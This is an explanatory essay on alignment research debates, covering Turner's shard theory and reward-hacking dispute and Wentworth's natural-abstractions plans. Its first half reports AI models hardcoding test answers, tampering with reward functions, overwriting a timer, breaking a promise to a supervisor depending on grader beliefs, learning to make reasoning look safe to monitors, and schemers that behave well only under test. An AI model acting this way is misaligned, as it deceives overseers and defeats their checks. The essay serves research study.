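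Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive AI was one of Turner's targets, agreed that it is invalid to count functions (the rules a network could compute). But he said he had always meant something else, such as counting the settings of a network's weights that produce a schemer. A co-author of his 2019 paper on the subject confirmed that they had never seriously considered counting functions. Turner didn't accept this. He argued that counting weight settings couldn't support a conclusion either, because Hubinger had also agreed that nobody understands the space of possible weights well enough to do it effectively. Turner seems right about that, but it leaves the probability of scheming unknown rather than low. Several commenters asked why he thought it was so low once the bad argument was gone, and one put it at 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

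Turner still worried that people would turn AIs into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to automate their decisions, that governments would misuse AI, and that wealth and power would end up in opaque automated systems. His memo explicitly excluded training meant to produce autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable outcomes, he agreed that it "could be a very bad idea".

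That exception has since become more important. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, called the memo "deeply confused" in a later review for LessWrong. She argued that Bostrom was describing systems that keep learning and pursue long-term consequences, and that the newest language models, which are trained by reinforcement on their own reasoning, had already moved beyond the kind Turner discussed. She also thought it odd to take comfort in real training not reliably finding the policy with the most reward. If a design would be dangerous even when the learning works perfectly, she wrote, errors in the learning are unlikely to make it safe. Another reviewer thought the memo was valuable despite its weaknesses, because a flaw in one argument doesn't invalidate the others.

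### Does reward hacking refute the 2022 essay?

By 2025, many people thought *Reward is not the optimization target* was out of date because language models were cheating on their tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found such tricks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose. People asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the target after all.

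Turner drafted a post admitting that some of the essay's predictions had failed, but then decided that the essay had been about something else. He pointed out that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, like the hardcoded test answers. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the highest number. Turner's essay had denied only that training would make reward optimisation an AI's main goal, and he thinks nearly all the reward hacking people have observed is specification gaming.

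His best evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a version of Claude step by step towards tampering with its own reward. By Turner's count, the model changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The result partly supports him, but a model can pursue reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it predicts will score best. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for this. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward, or it may be using the words loosely, imitating text about AIs in its training data, or seeking reward for some other purpose.

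He did withdraw one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that a system can't come to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is, just as children love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward circuits. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model is already inclined to think about reward, training can strengthen that thought like any other, and by his theory a reward-seeking shard could form.

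Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. He also thinks that it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward, since one could simply tell it to, and that alignment in general looks much easier than he expected in 2022. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself. He would count himself wrong if a credible published result showed a system that

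- chooses more reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks;
- learned to do so through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, instead of finding unintended solutions to the task.

The last condition makes the prediction more likely to be true than the claim it is meant to test. A model that did whatever its grader rewarded and cared about nothing else would meet that condition only if it also interfered with the grading.

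Commenters on Turner's reply read the same evidence differently. One thought that OpenAI's o3 "wants" to solve the task in some weak sense, but that what it treats as "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it includes tampering with test code. This commenter agreed that o3 is not a pure reward optimiser and probably wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could, but thought that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning might become unsafe for reasons much like the ones people originally feared.

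Another commenter raised the case of an AI that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it read zero. One can see this as tampering with reward, or equally as deceiving a sensor without changing the reward function, since the timer can be treated as an input to that function, like a camera. Because such cases fit both descriptions, the commenter doubted that the distinction was very natural.

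### Models that side with the grader

An experiment from July 2026 comes closer to measuring the motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. This definition is broader than Turner's, and they don't discuss his essay.

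Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and the others at OpenAI. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed:

1. Take a feature of code that has an opposite, such as using one style of loop and not another.
2. Write many realistic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards the feature while another authority, for example OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite.
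3. Finetune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the feature.

The result is the grader gap:

gap = rate(grader for, authority against) − rate(grader against, authority for)

If the first copy used the feature 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent (invented numbers), the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The opposing authority is meant to rule out the simpler explanation that the documents just made the feature more familiar.

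The researchers applied this to successive versions of a model from an o3 training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or success. This belief affected the early version's behaviour much less.

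To check the method, they also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method seems to detect reward-seeking, although 33 points is a large gap for a model without that training.

On Turner's reading, none of this contradicts his claim, because the models didn't interfere with their grading and the experiment can't show whether they valued approval for itself. On another, less comfortable reading, those distinctions matter little in practice, because a model that is honest only while it believes honesty scores well may stop when it believes nobody is grading it, whatever its ultimate motive. Turner's literal claim has not been refuted so far, but it is a poor reason to expect systems trained by reinforcement learning to ignore reward.

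### Turner at Google DeepMind

Turner has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since 2023, on its scalable alignment team, and says he doesn't use LessWrong much any more. His main project there after steering was consistency training. Language models often change their answers for bad reasons. A model may change its answer to 2 + 2 from 4 to 5 if the prompt adds that a maths expert usually answers 5, or comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse if the request is put inside a fictional story. Developers usually correct this by training on fixed sets of good answers, which go out of date as policies and models change.

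In consistency training, the model supplies its own good answers. The researchers run it on a clean prompt and on the same prompt with the misleading material added, and train it to treat the second like the first. One version, which other researchers had developed, trains the model to write the same reply. Turner's team introduced another, activation consistency training, which makes the activations match by reducing

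L = Σ ‖h(added) − h(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations at corresponding tokens in the two prompts.

In posts from November 2025, Turner reported that training on replies cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Matching activations stopped fewer jailbreaks but caused hardly any extra refusals. The two methods also changed the model differently. Training on replies moved the activations further apart, and matching activations did little to make the replies more alike. Like steering, matching activations works on activations directly, but neither method requires anyone to identify a shard.

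A project Turner supervised in 2025 studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a monitor sees only the answers and training penalises the bad ones, the model may also learn to make its reasoning look safe, even though the reasoning is not penalised directly. The team's remedies helped in two of three settings.

Turner also now worries about "self-fulfilling misalignment". Language models are trained on a lot of text in which clever AIs deceive people or crave reward. A model that learns this stereotype, and also learns that it is itself a clever AI, may start to act that way. This is one of his reasons for thinking reward optimisation more likely than he did before. It also changes the emphasis of his 2022 account, in which values grew mainly out of an agent's own history of rewards. Here the inclination comes from the training text, and reinforcement learning only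 strengthens it.

Turner still doubts that scheming will arise by accident. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called deceptive alignment after pretraining alone "very unlikely" and offered to bet on it. But he has also considered how a scheming AI might behave. He has argued that making safety tests indistinguishable from real use wouldn't defeat a misaligned AI that plans ahead, because it would behave well in every situation it thought researchers could imitate and wait to misbehave in one they couldn't.

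### The theory's present standing

In his October 2024 retrospective, Turner called shard theory "broadly correct" but said that he and Pope had never got far into its interesting parts because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. He wished he had listed his claims as clear propositions, which would have been easier to criticise, and had called shard theory the shard "frame" instead of a theory. Reviewers had asked for much the same in 2022. He thought a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise someone who would write it.

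His summary of the theory had also become more modest. In it, a trained network computes intermediate concepts, influences on its decisions specialise according to those concepts, and all these influences together produce its behaviour. This is easier to defend than the 2022 version, in which shards bid and negotiated, but it is also closer to the default view that Ngo said the theory merely restated. Turner also found the theory less natural to apply to chatbots than to people or a maze-solving network, since it is hard to say what the shards of a model like Gemini would be.

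LessWrong holds a yearly review in which readers reassess older posts. Turner took the review of posts from 2022 as a sign that more people had valued the shard theory essays than he knew at the time. During the exchange with Ngo, one reader offered to interview Turner and write the missing introduction.

Since then, hardly anyone seems to have developed the theory itself. Turner's mentoring group is still called Team Shard, but the projects he highlights from 2024 and 2025 are about controlling and examining language models, and none of them formalises shards. The vocabulary has lasted better. The commenter who thought o3 wanted to solve its tasks added that this was "not the only shard", and expected readers to know what that meant. Turner recently criticised the name, though. When he urged people to say "self-fulfilling misalignment" instead of the catchier "hyperstition", he gave "shard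 theory" as another example of a name that sounds cool but gives newcomers no idea what it means.

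## Wentworth's yearly plans and the responses to them, 2022–2026

Wentworth kept working on theory while Turner moved to experiments. Around the end of each year, Wentworth published an update on his plan for solving alignment. The series began with *The Plan* (2021), in which he proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agency (what it means for something to have goals and act on them) and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. The table shows how his aims and expectations changed.

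| End of | Goal | Expected time left | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Understand agency, then build an AI that learns human values | Median of 10–15 years | |
| 2022 | Understand agency, then find out which targets an AI can express in its own concepts | 9–14 years | Learning human values became a long-term aim |
| 2023 | Understand agency and abstraction, use that for interpretability, then retarget the AI's search | No new estimate | Natural latents added |
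| 2024 | The same | About 10 years, or 2–3 if the newest models could soon improve themselves | Gave up hope of much help from the wider field |
| 2025 | The same | None given | Main focus moved beyond natural latents |

### Behind schedule in practice

At the end of 2022, Wentworth thought the plan was going "pretty well". He had privately expected it to take about eight years, three for the main concepts and five to put them into practice, and a year later he thought he was on schedule. He now thought that something like corrigibility might be a better target for an early AI than human values, and that experiments would be needed to find out which targets an AI's own concepts could express. He also gave a 40 per cent chance that alignment researchers would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

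The practical work was already behind Wentworth's goal of having efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022. Attempts in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch grid cells on and off, basically failed. He noted that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he wasn't too worried yet. He also reported a satisfying proof that natural abstractions have a convenient exponential form, but this was apparently the proof that he told his critics a few months later had failed.

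In late 2023, with natural latents worked out, Wentworth and Lorell tried to get to a product quickly. They spent three to four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They tried the easiest approach at each step, hoping it would either work or teach them something. It did neither, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

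This came close to a search for natural latents in a trained network, the direct test that seems to be missing from the published literature. One can't conclude much about the theory from the failure, because the pair took shortcuts and learned little about what had gone wrong. A reader recalled that Wentworth had reported good results with an image network in 2022. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was a small one for handwritten digits and that the new results were about as good, but that in 2022 he had been satisfied if he could move anything in a natural way. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

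By the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50 per cent. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his output. He also guessed that people were far too excited about OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, and thought that, if so, another AI slump was likely within about a year. No slump had come by August 2026, when language models wrote the Lean proof that he and Lorell had failed to find.

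### Why theory first

Wentworth gave his fullest defence of these priorities in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different plans, because they probably also block plans nobody has thought of. He thought understanding abstraction was the best candidate. Anyone who wants to retarget an AI's search has to know which structures in the network represent its concepts. Researchers usually choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, then find it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they are guessing the units when they should be discovering them, though many people think the problem is unavoidable in such a complicated system.

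He once held the more pessimistic view, but changed his mind after reading a book on the circuits inside cells. Gene networks are full of patterns that people can understand, although one might expect a random tangle because mutations can make almost any of the proteins that control genes act on almost any other.

Another worry is that any definition of a human concept will be slightly wrong, and that a powerful AI will exploit the error. Wentworth answered that approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. Suppose a stated objective f never differs from what people really want, u, by more than ε. If an AI picks the option x that scores highest on f, then for any other option y,

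u(x) ≥ f(x) − ε ≥ f(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Trouble comes when the approximation breaks down completely in some cases. Planners who reward a factory for the number of nails it makes get vast numbers of useless tacks, because the count stops tracking what they want once the factory starts making tacks.

Wentworth wants definitions of concepts that are as hard to exploit as mutual information, his model of a good definition. An engineer might check that a secure device leaks no signal correlated with its secrets, and still miss a leak. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks the square of the secret, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper gains 0.92 bits of information about the secret. If the mutual information between the signal and the secret is zero, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret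 from the signal, however clever the method.

He also argued that engineers can build a new kind of bridge that works the first time because they have theories of forces and materials. In his example, someone in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible should have studied materials and loads first, because building ever taller houses would have taken longer. Trial and error also fails when nobody notices the problem, and he expects the deadliest AI failures to be ones that nobody notices. He would change his strategy a lot only if he thought there were about 18 to 24 months left.

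Wentworth thinks that handing the research to AIs doesn't remove the need for theory, because people who don't understand a problem can't tell good answers from bad ones. Lorell's Lean proof is a partial exception, since Lean could confirm that it was correct even though Lorell hadn't studied it closely. But he and Wentworth first had to state the conjecture precisely, and nobody has done that for most questions about alignment.

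The plan leaves a lot of theory untested for long periods. Wentworth and Lorell mostly check their ideas by talking through cases, such as a solid object that a computer represents either as connected particles or as lit cells in a grid. When an idea seems workable, they program a small example. One critic on the forum argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complex system, many similar-looking ones miss the essence, and only regular experiments can tell them apart. Another reader worried that getting results for deep learning would be most of the difficulty, and that theorems about other settings wouldn't help much with that. Wentworth said he worried more that findings about today's networks would be of little use for tomorrow's.

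He also thought the field was studying the wrong networks. The word "dog" is already a human abstraction, so a researcher who studies a language model may learn only how words relate to one another. A network that generates images has to build dogs from pixels, which have a simpler relation to physical dogs. An interpretability researcher replied that the field is still asking how networks learn at all, and that the answers should be much the same whatever the network learns about. Wentworth agreed that the field is still at that stage, but thought its focus on language models was a large part of the reason.

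### The streetlight

Wentworth took his criticism of his colleagues further in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he called a postmortem. He compared most of them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He assumed that most alignment research is like this, linking to earlier arguments for the claim, and tried to explain how it had happened.

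Part of his explanation is selection. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, realises that she is getting nowhere, and switches to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. After enough of these decisions, most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not they are important. Selection also happens at AI companies, where a head who wants to move fast will adopt the views of whichever safety expert seems to permit it.

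The rest of the explanation is psychological. Carol reaches the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier almost without noticing, then finds a justification later. Wentworth thought that physicists often do see a way to start, and that effective altruism student clubs were recruiting people without enough technical training. He wanted the field to look for people at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, and thought they should form a community largely separate from the existing one.

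Two readers scored the postmortem for LessWrong's annual review. One, who gave it −4, thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems, that he was wrong about the background of MATS participants, and that most of the essay was a complaint about other people's taste. The other gave it +4 for its account of flinching and recruitment, but not +9, because they thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

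Wentworth had praised ILIAD, the alignment theory conference, as an exception. One of its organisers called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and feared they would make it harder to win support for theory. Another commenter answered that theory was far more neglected, so an additional researcher would achieve more there.

The selection argument is plausible, but it also applies to theorists, who can produce a neat theorem to show for a few months' work. The contest to lower the constant in Lorell's theorem is an example, since one of the main contributors doubted that the problem mattered much to the natural abstractions programme.

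### One foothold, two routes

*The Plan − 2025 Update*, published on 31 December 2025, kept the overall plan but announced that the main focus had moved. Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold on the problem of abstraction, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell had made a little progress from there and were now looking for the next foothold. They did not know what it would be, but saw two routes to finding it.

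On the "territory-first" route, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain concepts suit them, whatever kind of mind is observing. The box of gas is again the model case. Most of the pair's work up to then belonged here. Besides the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, they had ways to split a summary into parts, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit, and to sort things into clusters. Wentworth listed four open problems:

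- Engineers and scientists nearly always draw systems as boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. He wanted to know whether every high-level description can take this form, and why.
- Natural latents specify which information a summary must contain, but say little about how to represent it.
- They also don't provide the laws that connect the variables in a summary, or a general way to find those laws from the behaviour of a system's smallest parts.
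- Knowing a gas's temperature isn't enough to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region. One would first have to generate realistic conditions at the region's edge, which he didn't know how to do either.

Commenters suggested instead that people use such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. Textbooks instead show the structure of the simulation program that calculates the number. If the commenters are right, an AI with a better memory might not need boxes and lines.

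On the "mind-first" route, researchers train several networks on images or video of the real world and look for regularities in how they represent it. Wentworth hoped to learn how networks store structure from their environment before knowing what that structure is, and then to read natural abstractions out of the networks. He understood this route less well than the other. In 2023 he had hoped that the two routes would meet in a "grand theorem" that certain structures in any trained system come to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then build a "pragmascope", his name for an instrument that measures which parts of the world count as things.

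He thought the mind-first route would require something like singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the number and arrangement of good settings of a network's weights affect what it learns. One commenter objected that the theory's basic version describes an idealised learner that tries every possible setting, while real training only explores settings close to the current one. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place. The commenter roughly estimated that training would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is a constant, but only about e^(50c) steps per chunk if the network could learn it in useful chunks of at most 50 parts. With c = 0.1 (an invented value), training would take about 10⁴³ steps to find the whole solution at once, compared with about 3,000 for all twenty chunks. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but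 if it is right, what a network learns depends on which solutions it can reach in small steps, which the basic theory leaves out.

Another commenter asked how Wentworth's view of the time left had changed since 2024, because the update gave no estimate. Lorell's proof of August 2026 came later, but it settled an old question about natural latents and so strengthened existing work.

### How much progress?

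One reader of the 2025 update expected to see more progress if, as Wentworth had estimated in 2024, the pair had needed only three or four times their productivity to be on track. The comparison is a little unfair, since Wentworth had not said they had reached that productivity, and the reader had stopped following the research in detail in mid-2024.

The reader's deeper complaint was that Wentworth's method jumped from a few observations to the most general principles, which Francis Bacon had warned scientists not to do. One sign was that he used natural latents both for individual objects, such as a particular tree, and for categories, such as trees in general. Linguists who study meaning teach beginners to distinguish the two. The reader suggested studying individual words in detail and generalising slowly.

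A second commenter agreed, and said natural latents gave a slightly better understanding of some toy cases. The commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many different ideas go into both. The commenter also estimated that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had, and later said the number might be nearer 1,000. The commenter admitted giving few arguments, and the estimate can't be checked. But the comparison with an economy is a serious challenge to the programme, whose premise is that one compact theory covers gases, trees and human values.

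Both critics praised Wentworth. The first ranked him third as a writer on the philosophy of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter and ahead of Wittgenstein, whose work the critic admitted not knowing well. This critic mainly praised individual essays, such as one on how experiments often fail to measure what people think they measure, and ranked him lower for alignment research, behind Paul Christiano, Steven Byrnes and others. The second critic thought Wentworth was very likely in the top ten for understanding alignment.

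### Can anyone retarget a mind?

If AIs do learn human concepts, developers might be able to reward good behaviour and hope the AI adopts the right concept as its goal, without editing anything. Wentworth gave this about a 10 per cent chance of working. He wanted to set the goal directly because people make systematic mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, and the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes.

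The first critic doubted that the AI would contain a suitable concept. The critic argued that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours, and that the way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how human brains work. If so, developers would have to aim the AI at something indirect, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and an AI is unlikely to form that concept unprompted. Another commenter replied that even an AI built like a human brain would only be more likely to contain the right concepts, and developers would still have to find a way to aim the AI at them.

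The second critic thought the idea of retargeting made no sense, because a mind's values aren't stored in one place. In people, they consist of habits, principles, situational drives and relationships, and each works only in combination with the rest. (This is close to shard theory, though the critic didn't mention it.) To change such a mind's long-term aims precisely, one might as well write a new mind. The critic asked what edit would make a person devote their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and then do something monstrous they had no prior wish to do. The critic thought that making them enjoy number theory wouldn't be enough.

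A commenter defended retargeting by arguing that if you imagine having completely different goals, the plans you come up with aren't much worse than your real ones. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and working on each in turn, so their planning must be able to switch targets all the time. An edit that triggered this ability and kept it running would already redirect much problem-solving.

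The critic accepted that this could work for about ten minutes at a time but doubted that it would work for longer. Suppose someone is alone on an island for 50 years with everything they need, and an edit to their mind at the start is meant to keep them working on one algebra problem. Sooner or later they will wonder why they are doing it. Removing the tendency to ask such questions would probably ruin their mathematics, since solving a hard problem depends on asking which questions are worth pursuing. A false memory of being promised rescue when they succeed would help only if a real promise would, and making a real promise would be simpler.

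After several hours of trying to design a better edit, the critic became somewhat more hopeful that one could work for well-defined research problems, if perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort is enough. Human values are a harder target, because the edit would have to keep working despite everything the AI later learns about itself.

A similar argument had taken place under the postmortem a year earlier. One researcher thought advanced AIs would rely on heuristics, because searching through possibilities is slow and training rewards efficiency. Others pointed to OpenAI's reasoning models, which get better results by spending longer on a problem and which users can redirect with a new prompt. The researcher replied that users had always been able to redirect chatbots this way, and that if the same holds for superintelligent systems, there will have been no alignment problem to solve.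 Retargeting is meant for an AI that has gone wrong, and the researcher seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would contain an explicit goal for developers to replace.

The defenders have shown that a capable mind can adopt a goal for a while, but none of their examples shows the adopted goal lasting, which Wentworth's plan requires.

### Size, money and readers

The *Natural abstractions* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the programme full-time, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. Only one of the outputs it lists is by Wentworth and Lorell, and some of the others came from people pursuing their own questions. One is by a team that includes Leon Lang, a co-author of the 2023 critique.

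Wentworth has applied for funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other long-term dangers. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, the evaluator of his application told him he had written little about his current main research direction, and suggested that they discuss it publicly so that others could learn about it too.

On the forum, his criticism of the field attracted more votes than his plans did. The postmortem had 328 points when one of its reviewers looked, while later listings show 123 for the 2024 update and 96 for the 2025 update. The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner has 246 points on *Natural Abstraction*, LessWrong's page for the topic. These figures measure what forum readers enjoyed or found important, and are weak evidence of whether the mathematics is useful. One reader who reviewed the 2023 plan liked it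 because it finally made clear what people in this kind of research do.
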